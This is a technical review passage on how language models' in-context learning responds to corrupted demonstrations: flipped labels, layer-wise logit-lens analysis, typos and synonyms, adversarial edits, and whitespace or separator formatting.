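Models do not always copy an answer that appears in the prompt. Kossen and colleagues included the test question itself among ten SST-2 demonstrations, so a model could copy the answer. One copy of the question raised accuracy with flipped labels, but not to 100%. With four copies, every model was always right, whatever the labels.

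### Why the 2022 experiment saw so little

Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why random labels barely lowered scores in the 2022 experiment. The experiment did not measure probabilities, most of its tests used 16 demonstrations, only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and some of its models scored close to chance.

The argument about prompt length is convincing because the harm from random labels grew as prompts got longer, as it did in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. The argument about guessing is also sound, as Min and colleagues had acknowledged.

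Measuring probabilities matters less than the study's emphasis on it suggests, because accuracy also fell sharply in long prompts, by 49 points for Falcon-40B on AG News. With random labels, the Llama models' accuracy could fall close to chance. At least for long prompts, this undermines the 2022 suggestion that people without labelled data could pair their texts with random labels.

Model size is the weakest of the four reasons. On SST-2, the drop did not grow steadily with the size of the Llama-2 model. On three paraphrase and inference datasets, only the 70-billion-parameter version lost more than about 4 points, but the smaller versions had trouble scoring above chance, so the fourth reason largely explains their smaller drops. The list also omits channel scoring, which made models less sensitive to labels in later tests.

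The study also disputes the claim by Wei and colleagues that large models can override their priors while small ones do not change their predictions. It is right about the small models. When sorting subjective from objective sentences, Llama-2-7B did as well with flipped labels as with ordinary ones. Its score fell 40 points with random labels on the same dataset, so it was not just guessing.

The evidence supports the first half of the claim better than the second. Wei and colleagues tested whether a model's answers reverse, and Llama-2-70B's answers did reverse on several datasets. Kossen and colleagues used a stricter test, which was whether the model becomes as confident as it is with ordinary labels. Their own results also show larger Llama-2 models adopting the flipped rule more fully on SST-2 and hate speech, though not on AG News.

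Gao and Gao used probabilities to measure how the two influences change with size. For each prompt they took the log probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label. Call this margin M when the labels have their ordinary meaning and M′ when they are flipped. Then

part that follows the demonstrations: R = (M + M′)/2

part that follows the words' meaning: P = (M − M′)/2.

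The two parts add together when the labels are ordinary and act in opposite directions when the labels are flipped. In four Qwen3 models given twelve demonstrations, both parts grew with model size, but R grew faster.

| Qwen3 model | R | P | Flipped-label margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

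The largest of these models gave the flipped label nearly three times the probability of the ordinary one (e^1.05 ≈ 2.9). The change across model sizes is gradual. A small model that still answers according to its prior may already be using the demonstrations a good deal, which accuracy alone would not show.

### Reading predictions layer by layer

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have computed the right one, or may have computed it and then replaced it. Output probabilities cannot distinguish these cases, so Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, examined the model's intermediate layers.

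A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a running vector, and every layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and of a small network called an MLP to that vector. At the end, a fixed matrix W turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies this last step early:

scores after layer ℓ = W · LayerNorm(h_ℓ),

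where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and LayerNorm is a standard rescaling. The result is what the model would predict if all later layers added nothing.

The experiments covered eleven models of up to 20 billion parameters, fourteen classification datasets and up to 40 demonstrations. In the main condition, the researchers flipped the labels, which the paper calls "permuted" labels. They adjusted accuracy for a model's constant preference for one label. With two classes, an answer counted as correct if the right label's probability was above that label's median probability for the dataset.

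With 40 demonstrations, permuted labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points and random labels lowered it by 15. This is close to the two-to-one ratio expected when a model follows the labels on only some questions. On datasets with more than two classes, GPT-J also chose the permuted label about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as with none, so it was learning the wrong rule.

In the early layers, correct and permuted demonstrations led to similar accuracy. Accuracy then diverged at about the same depth on almost every dataset. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the gap reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B, this happened between layers 13 and 17. With permuted labels, accuracy fell in the later layers, a decline that Halawi and colleagues call overthinking.

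If later layers lower accuracy, reading out the prediction from an earlier layer should raise it. The table gives average accuracy for predictions read out after layer 16 of GPT-J, layer 30 of GPT-2 XL and layer 32 of GPT-NeoX.

| Model | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, stopped early | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
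| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J shows a clear gain. Even in GPT-J, stopping early recovered 10 of the 28 points, and a gap of 16 points remained between correct and permuted labels. Stopping early also helped other models (Llama-2-7B did better on all fourteen datasets when stopped after layer 19), but GPT-J is an unusually favourable case. The effect also depends on the prompt's wording. GPT-J's accuracy on SST-2 rose and then fell in ten of fifteen prompt formats.

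When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and gave wrong demonstrations, stopping early no longer beat guessing. With the original labels, the correct answer in the middle layers must therefore have come from the prior, that is, from the ordinary meaning of the labels.

### Attention heads that copy wrong labels

Removing only the attention heads after layer 16 of GPT-J raised accuracy with permuted labels to 47.6%, almost the same accuracy as when everything in those layers was removed. When only the MLPs were removed, accuracy was 38.0%. This suggested that the late heads were retrieving wrong labels from the demonstrations.

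Earlier research had described induction heads, which find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar with classes. In a toy task with permuted labels, for instance, vegetables have the label "sport". Given "beet", such a head attends to the word "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". They scored each head by

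attention to labels of the same class − (attention to labels of other classes)/(C − 1),

where C is the number of classes.

They then set the output of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, to zero. This reduced the gap between correct and permuted labels by an average of 38.9% over the fourteen datasets. Accuracy with correct labels fell by only about 1.3 points, and removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. The researchers chose the five heads using only the toy task, so they could not have picked them to suit the other datasets.

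On the toy task, these heads raised the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

The averages for other kinds of wrong label are less reliable. With random labels, the gap shrank by 31% on average, but that average includes 116% for the paraphrase dataset MRPC, where removing random heads also shrank the gap by 47%. Percentages of a gap become unstable when the gap is small, and the effect ratio in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* has the same weakness.

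The researchers call these components "false induction heads", which is slightly misleading because the scoring formula does not depend on whether a label is true. A head that copies the label of similar examples would help when the labels are right, especially with meaningless labels, where the model has no other information to use.

The layer-by-layer results indicate that GPT-J often reached a better answer partway through its layers, and that labels from the demonstrations later displaced it. Behavioural tests could not have shown this, because an accuracy of 37% is also compatible with a model that is no longer following the task. A wrong final answer is therefore poor evidence that wrong demonstrations have erased a model's prior.

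### Later tests of this account

Liu reports a sharper version of the same pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, using eight demonstrations that all had the same wrong label. The logit lens gave nearly 100% accuracy at layers 9 to 11 and 0% by layer 14. But all the test items described dogs, so a layer that favoured "dog" for any input would also score 100%. Even with balanced demonstrations, accuracy later fell to 49%. It is therefore unclear how much information about the correct labels the middle layers contained.

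A second experiment by Liu is more convincing. Liu ran Pythia-1B on a prompt with good demonstrations, copied the attention outputs of three layers, and inserted them into a run with the uniform wrong labels. The probability of the correct answer rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% it had with the good demonstrations. The labels evidently act through attention in those layers. However, setting the most suspect heads to zero did not help, although it had helped in GPT-J.

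In the tasks Jiao and colleagues used, the model has no useful prior for the demonstrations to displace. They trained simple classifiers to detect each rule in the model's inner vectors, and found traces of both the correct and the corrupted rule in the early and middle layers. The logit lens showed confidence in either rule only in the late layers. Removing a few attention heads improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms in Llama-3.2-3B, but by no more than 2% in Qwen3-4B. So overthinking, in which later layers spoil a right answer, describes conflicts between demonstrations and a prior better than conflicts among demonstrations.

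There is also some doubt about what induction heads mainly do. Yang and colleagues found that they overlap much more with heads that steer the output towards the set of possible labels than with heads that pick the correct one. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked around the top 20% for steering towards the label set and around the top 50% for picking the correct label. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) also objects that copying cannot produce a label that is missing from the prompt.

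The most detailed account so far, by Gao and Gao, supports class-based copying but attributes it to many more heads. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers mark each label with the class of the sentence before it. About ninety heads in the upper layers then find the labels whose class matches the question and copy them. Removing twenty of the ninety lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing any single one lowered it by at most 0.09. If other models work this way, removing only five heads would understate how much copying contributes.

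Halawi and colleagues describe a process in which an answer from the model's prior appears first and the labels from the demonstrations come in later. Gao and Gao, however, conclude that the meaning of the label words also enters largely in the late layers, where it competes with the copied labels.

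## Typos and synonyms in the example questions

Typos and synonyms change only the wording of the example questions and leave the answers correct. If accuracy falls when only the demonstrations contain them, the model must be sensitive to the demonstrations' text. But many experiments also alter the test question, and then much of the loss can come from the model misreading that question.

### How researchers make the typos and synonyms

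Zheng and Saparov used school maths problems, including one about a woman who sells the eggs her ducks lay. Here is part of one sentence from it in three versions:

```
Original:  She sells the remainder at the farmers' market daily for $2
Typo:      She sells the remainder at the farmers' market daily ofr $2
Synonym:   She sells the residue at the farmers' market daily for $2
```

The typo program swaps neighbouring characters in about one token in ten. It skips numbers, so the answer to the problem stays the same. This tests whether the model can still recognise a word like "for" when it is misspelled as "ofr" and split into unfamiliar fragments.

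The synonym program replaces about one noun or verb in five, usually with a real word made of familiar tokens, so it tests whether the model recognises the meaning. But WordNet lists many words under several meanings, and the program does not check which one fits. In the duck problem, it also turned "day" into "sidereal day", which is about four minutes shorter than an ordinary day.

Because the program treats each occurrence of a word separately, it can give one thing several names. In another example, Elsa has 5 cars, Anna has 2 more "vehicles", and the question is how many "automobiles" they have together. The model has to treat all three words as synonyms, which the original problem did not require.

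Researchers use many other perturbation methods. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) also takes synonyms from WordNet, but it adds character noise by replacing letters with random letters, digits or punctuation marks, which destroys more information than swapping letters.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, imitate human typing mistakes. Their program replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It never changes the first letter of a word. On average, volunteers and paid participants judged 10 of 15 English sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when the typos were generated without regard to the keyboard layout.

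Models also handle realistic typos better than random ones. With about four typos for every ten words, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model solved 42.7% of maths problems when the typos were keyboard-based and 26.0% when they were random. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training text contains common human errors. Measured robustness to typos therefore depends a good deal on which kind the researchers used.

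Unfamiliar fragments may explain less of the damage from typos than one would expect. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports a test that split each word at a random point without changing any letters. Qwen3-30B, a recent model, scored 93.5%, compared with 94.1% for normally split text. It can evidently read familiar words in unfamiliar pieces, so the changed letters probably cause much of the harm.

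### Four combinations of clean and altered text

Suppose a researcher adds typos to the demonstrations, keeps the test question clean, and sees accuracy fall by five points. The typos may have made the demonstrations less informative. Or the demonstrations may be just as informative but no longer resemble the question. To separate these effects, the researcher needs to test both clean and altered demonstrations with both clean and altered questions.

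Let A be the accuracy when everything is clean, D the damage from altering the demonstrations, Q the damage from altering the question, and M the cost of a mismatch between them. If these effects simply add up, the four accuracies are:

| | Clean question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations | A | A − Q − M |
| Altered demonstrations | A − D − M | A − D − Q |

Altering the demonstrations lowers accuracy by D + M when the question is clean and by D − M when the question is altered. The average of these two losses is D, and half their difference is M. An experiment with only one column of the table cannot separate D from M.

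The formula assumes that a mismatch reduces accuracy equally in both directions. The four accuracies can't be used to check this assumption because all of them are needed to calculate the four unknowns.

### Zheng and Saparov's results

Zheng and Saparov tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. They prompted the models in three ways. Chain-of-thought demonstrations show the reasoning before the answer, least-to-most demonstrations break the problem into smaller questions, and the zero-shot method only asks the model to think step by step.

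Besides typos and synonyms, they tried repeating a sentence from the problem and inserting the first step of the solution, which they call a shortcut. In the first experiment, they altered only the test question. The few-shot prompts had one clean demonstration. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost the following amounts of accuracy on GSM8K, with each range covering the three prompting methods:

| Alteration to the question | Loss in accuracy |
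|---|---|
| Synonyms | 9.7 to 12.2 points |
| Repeated sentence | 4.6 to 6.2 points |
| Typos | 3.4 to 4.4 points |

The paper's charts show 95% confidence intervals. For an accuracy of 75% on 1,000 questions, the interval would be about 2.7 points on either side. Synonyms reduce accuracy by much more than that, but the difference between typos and repetition is too small to rank them with confidence.

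Zheng and Saparov suggest that synonyms hurt most because they create phrases that rarely occur in ordinary text. This is plausible, but some of the substitutions also make the problem harder or change its meaning. Mismatch with the demonstration cannot be the main cause, because the zero-shot method used no demonstration and its score still fell by at least 9.7 points.

A model can also reach the correct answer without interpreting the altered text correctly. In one of the paper's examples, the model called the duck eggs "orchids" throughout its reasoning and still arrived at the correct answer of $18.

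Other studies differ on which alteration is worse. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), in which a language model graded student answers, found that synonyms in the answers did the most damage. In some cases the new word changed the meaning or broke the grammar, which gave the grader a reason to mark the answer wrong. In *Code Roulette* (2025), typos in the request changed the programs that four models wrote much more than synonyms did. But that study raised the typo rate until the requests were close to unreadable, and it measured how much the code changed rather than whether it worked. Ranking typos and synonyms in general would require comparable amounts of each, and it is unclear how many swapped letters are equivalent to one synonym.

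In the second experiment, Zheng and Saparov always altered the test question and varied how many of the eight demonstrations had the same kind of alteration. Accuracy mostly rose as that number increased. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K, altering all eight demonstrations instead of none raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points, excluding typos. The gains ranged from 1.1 to 11.4 points.

This average covers six comparisons, from three alterations and two prompting methods. Without the largest gain, the average is only about 1.9 points, so one result accounts for much of the effect. Adding typos to more demonstrations brought no improvement.

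The second experiment measures M − D, because the question is always altered. A gain of 3.5 points means removing the mismatch helped by 3.5 points more than the altered text in the demonstrations hurt. The flat result for typos means M and D were about equal, either because both were close to zero or because both were substantial. Testing altered demonstrations with a clean question would distinguish these cases, but Zheng and Saparov did not run that test.

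### Robustness or a cue about what to expect

The paper's title says that noisy demonstrations make models "more robust". A more modest interpretation is that the demonstrations show the model what sort of question to expect. If the model has become more robust in general, it should do at least as well on clean questions and better on questions with other kinds of noise. If it has only learned what to expect, the demonstrations should help less with other kinds of noise and might make clean questions slightly harder. Zheng and Saparov always altered the question in the same way as the demonstrations, so their results fit both interpretations.

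Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. They altered the input by splitting it into tokens at random, so "revolution" might reach the model as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" instead of one token. This breaks up tokens as a typo would, but leaves the text unchanged. The table shows their results for a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters, given ten demonstrations and averaged over seven datasets.

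| | Question split normally | Question split at random |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations split normally | 73.0% | 66.3% |
| Demonstrations split at random | 71.8% | 69.8% |

With normal demonstrations, randomly splitting the question lowered the score by 6.7 points. Randomly splitting the demonstrations as well recovered about half of that loss. The formula attributes about 2.4 points to the mismatch (M). D is slightly negative, at −1.2, which means that random splitting did not make the demonstrations less useful.

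One dataset tests knowledge of the letters within words, and splitting words into smaller pieces can help with that task. Without this dataset, M is 1.9 and D is −0.3, so the conclusion is much the same.

The results on normally split questions are some evidence that the model adjusts to how its demonstrations are split. Randomly split demonstrations lowered accuracy on these questions in five of the seven datasets, though most of the average loss comes from CommonsenseQA, where accuracy fell from 68.3% to 62.3%. With the same demonstrations, the model did slightly better on randomly split CommonsenseQA questions (63.8%), as one would expect if it had adjusted to the random splitting.

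However, the splitting did not have to match exactly to help. Demonstrations split by a different random method, which favours some splits over others, raised accuracy on randomly split questions to 69.3%, almost as high as with the matching method. The model seems to learn something general about fragmented text. Neither study tried the much harder test of whether typos in the demonstrations would help with synonyms in the question.

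An earlier study of typos is less helpful than its design suggests. In *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to pick out details such as names and times from requests to a dialogue system. They tested clean and noisy demonstrations on both clean requests and requests with typos. As demonstrations, they used either whole requests or single labelled phrases, and chose them at random or by similarity to the test request. The next table gives F1 scores for these four ways of constructing the demonstrations, with M from the formula above.

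| Demonstrations | Clean, clean request | Clean, typos in request | Noisy, clean request | Noisy, typos in request | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole requests, random | 76.9 | 58.7 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 7.5 |
| Whole requests, similar | 56.5 | 54.8 | 61.4 | 51.7 | −4.1 |
| Phrases, random | 74.1 | 62.2 | 78.4 | 58.5 | −4.0 |
| Phrases, similar | 53.7 | 52.9 | 70.5 | 51.7 | −9.0 |

Matching noise appears to help in the top row but hurt in the other three. Each score comes from only 30 requests, so the differences may well be due to chance. The noisy demonstrations also contained several kinds of alteration, including deleted words and paraphrases, so they did not closely match the typos in the requests.

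The best evidence on matching typos comes from Zhao and colleagues, who put typos at the same rate in the demonstrations and the question. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 0, 1, 3 and 5 demonstrations. The gap between clean and altered prompts hardly changed as the number of demonstrations grew, but it should have shrunk if typos in the demonstrations taught a model to read typos. This agrees with Zheng and Saparov's flat result for typos.

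Zheng and Saparov think that typos are an exception because they are common in training text, so the model has little to learn from a few more. The better scores with lifelike typos support this. Zheng and Saparov's own result also has a simpler explanation. Typos had lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by only about 4 points, so even a perfect adjustment could not have gained much more than that, and a partial one would be easy to miss.

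### Noise in the demonstrations alone

Few studies, even in 2025 and 2026, put typos or synonyms only in the demonstrations. *Code Roulette* and *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* altered the text the model had to respond to, and Zhao and colleagues altered both that text and the demonstrations. Steger and colleagues altered only the demonstrations in one condition, but did not change the spelling. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, also edited only the demonstrations, but their edits kept an example correct while making it misleading.

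The closest substitute is *An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation* (Chitale, Gala and Dabre, 2024), which altered the demonstrations and left the test sentence clean. It tested models of about 7 billion parameters with 1, 4 or 8 demonstrations. One alteration, called span noise, deletes runs of one to three characters or replaces them with a random character, so the result resembles text with many typos.

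Noise in the demonstrations generally made the models' translations worse, even though the instruction was clear and the test sentence had no errors. Span noise did the most harm in most model families. Noise in the example translations usually did more harm than noise in the original sentences, which correspond to the questions discussed here. BLOOM-7B, for example, tolerated noise in the original sentences but did much worse with noise in the translations. *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) reports a similar asymmetry in GPT models and concludes that a rough approximation of the input text is enough.

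Some models were exceptions. BLOOMZ-7B and ALMA-7B, which had extra training on tasks or translation, were also sensitive to noise in the original sentences. Llama 2 7B, by contrast, translated better with noisy demonstrations than with clean ones. Chitale and colleagues compare this to regularisation, in which noise during training keeps a model from fitting random quirks in its data. But in-context learning involves no training, so the comparison does not explain the improvement. The clean demonstrations may not have been helping this model much.

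When only some demonstrations were noisy, the noisy ones did more harm next to the test sentence than at the start of the prompt. In classification, the last labels likewise have more influence than earlier ones. Chitale and colleagues advise putting the cleanest demonstrations last.

All these losses combine D and M. A model may translate a clean sentence worse because it learned less from the noisy examples, or because they led it to expect or produce noisy text. Noise in the translations has a stronger effect, which suggests that part of the loss comes from copying errors into the output.

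### Random and worst-case edits

Random noise tests how typical errors affect a model, but some researchers look for the edits that do the most harm. Suppose that 4% of the possible edits to each question would make a model's correct answer wrong. A random edit to each question would then lower that model's accuracy by 4% on average, while the worst edit to each would lower it to zero.

Steger and colleagues trained a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on the dataset about letters in words, where it reached 94.0% with normal splitting. Random splitting of the question reduced this to 64.2%, and worst-case splitting reduced it to 6.1%, even though a human reader would see the same text in all three cases.

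Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, tested worst-case edits to demonstrations and questions separately, using LLaMA-2-7B with eight demonstrations. They report losses relative to clean accuracy. Converted into accuracy and averaged over their six classification datasets, the results are:

| Worst-case edits | Accuracy |
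|---|---|
| None | 79.9% |
| To the demonstrations only | 60.7% |
| To the question, mainly typos | 39.2% |
| To the question, words with similar meanings | 36.3% |
| To the question, words that fit the context | 24.8% |

Edits to the demonstrations lowered accuracy by 19 points, a large drop given that the labels were correct and the question was clean. Edits to the question lowered it far more. On the inference dataset RTE, worst-case typos in the question reduced accuracy to 13%. Because the researchers selected edits that produced wrong answers, this score does not suggest that the model learned a reversed rule, as a score so far below chance would if the labels had been flipped.

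Yu and colleagues also chose demonstrations by their similarity to the question instead of at random. This made the model somewhat less vulnerable to edits in the question but more vulnerable to edits in the demonstrations. For demonstration edits, the relative loss rose from 24% to between 28% and 31%, depending on how they measured similarity. They think the model relies more on demonstrations that resemble the question, which would explain why similar demonstrations help when clean and do more harm when tampered with.

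The harmful edits to demonstrations did not transfer to other models, whereas most of the edits to questions did. If the demonstration edits had removed information that any model needs from a demonstration, other models should have done worse too. The 19-point loss therefore probably reflects weaknesses of LLaMA-2-7B more than the value of the edited text.

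## Whitespace, separators and scrambled text

An extra space or line break doesn't change the words in a demonstration, and a human reader may not notice it, but the model receives a different sequence of tokens. If the model's accuracy falls, the cause must be the form of the prompt, because the questions and answers are the same.

### How a space changes the tokens

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens and replaces each one with an ID number. The model uses this number to look up a list of learned values. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation gives an example with and without a space at the start:

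```
"Hello world"   -> 15496, 995
" Hello world"  -> 18435, 995
```

GPT-2's tokenizer treats a space as part of the word after it, so "Hello" has one vocabulary entry with a space before it and another without. Adding a space before "Hello world" changes the first token's number from 15496 to 18435. The number for "world" stays the same because "world" follows a space in both versions. The model has to learn from its training text that 15496 and 18435 stand for the same word, since the numbers don't indicate it.

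The same tokenizer encodes a double line break as either one token (628) or two (198 and 198), depending on whether a space follows. Adding a space after the line break can therefore change the tokens on both sides of the space.

A space before the label matters more directly because the model has to predict the label. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space before it is token 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two ways of reading a model's choice after "Answer:", both of which give the same complete text. One puts the space in the prompt and compares the probabilities of the bare letters. The other compares the probabilities of letter tokens that include the space.

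On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% with bare letters and 63.9% with the space included. Five demonstrations narrowed this gap only slightly, from 2.5 points to 1.9. The gap disappeared when the labels were numbers, because the tokenizer always separates a space from a digit, so both methods end in the same token. This is good evidence that tokenisation caused the difference. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the gap exceeded 11 points on one dataset.

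Some whitespace changes never reach the model. *TokSuite* (2025) describes tokenizers that collapse repeated spaces, tabs and line breaks into a single space, and others that preserve them. With the first kind, doubling a space cannot affect accuracy, so researchers should check that a change alters the token IDs before they call a model robust to it.

Training also affects how well a model handles such changes. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) split ordinary text into single characters. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 could not produce sensible output from it, while versions trained to follow instructions did much better. Many of the label experiments used base models, so a whitespace result from a chat model may not apply to those experiments.

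### Equivalent formats, different scores

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much accuracy depends on layout. They wrote a grammar that builds prompt formats from fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules set the capitalisation, the numbering of options and the characters that join the fields. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, as these do:

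```
Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>

PASSAGE <text>
ANSWER <text>
```

The researchers drew 10 equivalent formats at random for each of 53 tasks and kept the demonstrations and their order fixed. The median spread between the highest and lowest accuracy on a task was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

Some of this spread is due to chance, because it measures the gap between the best and worst formats. If ten formats were equally good and a model with 70% accuracy made independent errors on 1,000 questions in each, the spread would still average about 4.5 points. The real contribution of chance should be smaller, since the formats share their test questions, but the median spread still overstates the effect of format. Stronger evidence that format matters is that a fifth of the tasks had spreads of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting.

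The problem persisted with more demonstrations and larger models. In a search over 320 formats, a quarter of the tasks had spreads of at least 29 points for LLaMA-2-70B with one demonstration, and at least 31 points with five. GPT-3.5 was less sensitive. Its median spread was 6.4 points, compared with 17.1 for LLaMA-2-70B with one demonstration, even though the researchers scored GPT-3.5 using a method that tends to give larger spreads. Something other than size may explain the difference, but instruction tuning alone did not remove the spread in Falcon-7B.

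The scoring method can even reverse which format is better. In one task, the model sorts passages into four types of stereotype. The researchers either compared the probabilities of the permitted answers or checked the text that the model wrote:

| Format | Comparing permitted answers | Checking written text |
|---|---|---|
| "passage:" and "answer:" | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| "passage" and "answer" | 82.6% | 33.2% |

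The score of 4.3% is far below the 25% expected from random guessing, even though no label was wrong. A model could score this low by almost always picking one rare type, so, as with Liu's single-label prompts, a score below chance doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned a reversed rule.

Changing only spaces sometimes had a large effect too. On one task, deleting the space after "input::" and "output::" raised accuracy from 41.8% to 61.6%. Such large effects were unusual. When the researchers measured accuracy by comparing the permitted answers, only 11% of single changes to a format moved it by 5 points or more. They also varied the gap between a word such as "Option" and its number, using no space, one space, two spaces or a tab. This choice did not clearly separate the accuracy distributions on any task, though their test would miss an effect of a few points.

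Researchers cannot avoid the issue by adopting a neutral layout, because none exists. When one format did worse than another with LLaMA-2-7B, it also did worse with LLaMA-2-13B in only 57% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. Sclar and colleagues also changed the format of the demonstrations and the test question together, so their results do not show how much of the effect came from the demonstrations.

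### One character between demonstrations

A later experiment comes closer to altering the demonstrations alone. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the demonstrations. They tried 30 characters, including punctuation marks and a line break. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the best and worst character on three multiple-choice datasets.

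| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are just as brittle as smaller ones. This conclusion depends on the CommonsenseQA results, because the larger Llama model was slightly less sensitive on the other two datasets. Their prompts also seem to have suited the models poorly. Even with the best separator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 52.0% on MMLU, whereas *Mind the Gap* reports 67% to 69% for the same model with no demonstrations. A better prompt might have reduced the sensitivity.

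GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, from 33.0% to 78.6%, mostly because of two characters, the question mark and the colon. Without them, its lowest score was 61.0%. The researchers also had to replace the program that extracted GPT-4o's answers because it misread them, so some of the remaining variation may come from extraction.

The most informative test compared spaces with line breaks as separators between demonstrations. It used Banking77, a dataset of customers' requests to a bank, with the labels replaced by meaningless ones such as "class_00". The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could be as low as 20% with spaces and as high as 80% with line breaks. Since the labels had no meaning, the model could reach 80% only by using the input-label mapping in the demonstrations, which was also present when spaces separated them. A model can therefore be sensitive to whitespace and still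 rely heavily on the content of its demonstrations.

A line break probably helps the model find where each demonstration ends. In a list-lookup task, the model's attention to the correct entry was 25% stronger with line breaks than with spaces. Adding a sentence that named the separator also raised the average score of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on CommonsenseQA from 52.2% to 77.8%. That sentence contains no information about the questions, so the model must already have had the knowledge to answer many of the questions it had been getting wrong.

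### Corrupting four parts of a prompt

*Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues, 2024) compares form with meaning by corrupting both in the same prompts. The study tested ten models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on ten datasets, with four demonstrations and 100 test questions per dataset. The prompts have four parts: a task instruction, the demonstrations' inputs, their labels, and a short inline instruction after each input, such as "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?"

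Structural corruption adds or removes parts of the prompt, while semantic corruption keeps a part in place but destroys its meaning. For example, semantic corruption may replace an instruction with random words or an input with a random sentence from the web. The table gives average scores for six of the models.

| Model | Clean prompt | Unrelated inputs | Random words as labels | Random words as instructions |
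|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 41.7 | 3.7 | 40.4 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 42.6 | 40.7 | 1.8 | 41.5 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 45.6 | 44.6 | 3.4 | 40.5 |
| OPT-IML, 30 billion | 67.7 | 67.6 | 46.5 | 49.8 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 45.9 | 40.7 | 2.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 64.5 | 50.5 | 1.2 | 48.2 |

Unrelated inputs did little harm to most models but lowered Llama-2-70B's score by 14 points (the paper's text gives 18). With wrong labels from the correct label set, nine models lost 0 to 6 points and Llama-2-70B lost 18.6.

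When random words replaced the labels in the demonstrations, nearly every model scored almost zero, a much larger loss than in the 2022 experiment. Much of this difference comes from the scoring. Shivagunde and colleagues let the model write its answer and required an exact match with the original label, so a model that copied the new label words scored zero. Min and colleagues had the model choose among the real labels. A score near zero in the newer experiment shows that the demonstrations determined which words the model wrote, but the model may still have been able to tell the classes apart.

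According to the study, models of 30 billion parameters or more are more sensitive to meaning than smaller ones. The results for instructions support this fairly well. Replacing the instructions with random words lowered scores by an average of 1.0 point for the four smaller models and 10.8 points for the six larger ones. But three of the larger models had extra training on instructions or conversations, while none of the smaller ones did, so size may not be the only cause.

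The evidence is weaker for demonstrations. Unrelated inputs lowered the smaller models' scores by 1.3 points on average and the larger models' by 5.2, or 3.4 without Llama-2-70B. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so several of the individual drops could be due to chance.

### Why repeated text helps

Shivagunde and colleagues also found that repeating the inline instruction raised accuracy. Llama-2-70B scored 35.1% when the instruction appeared only after the test question and 64.5% when it also appeared in all four demonstrations. Adding it to just one demonstration raised accuracy to 62.0%.

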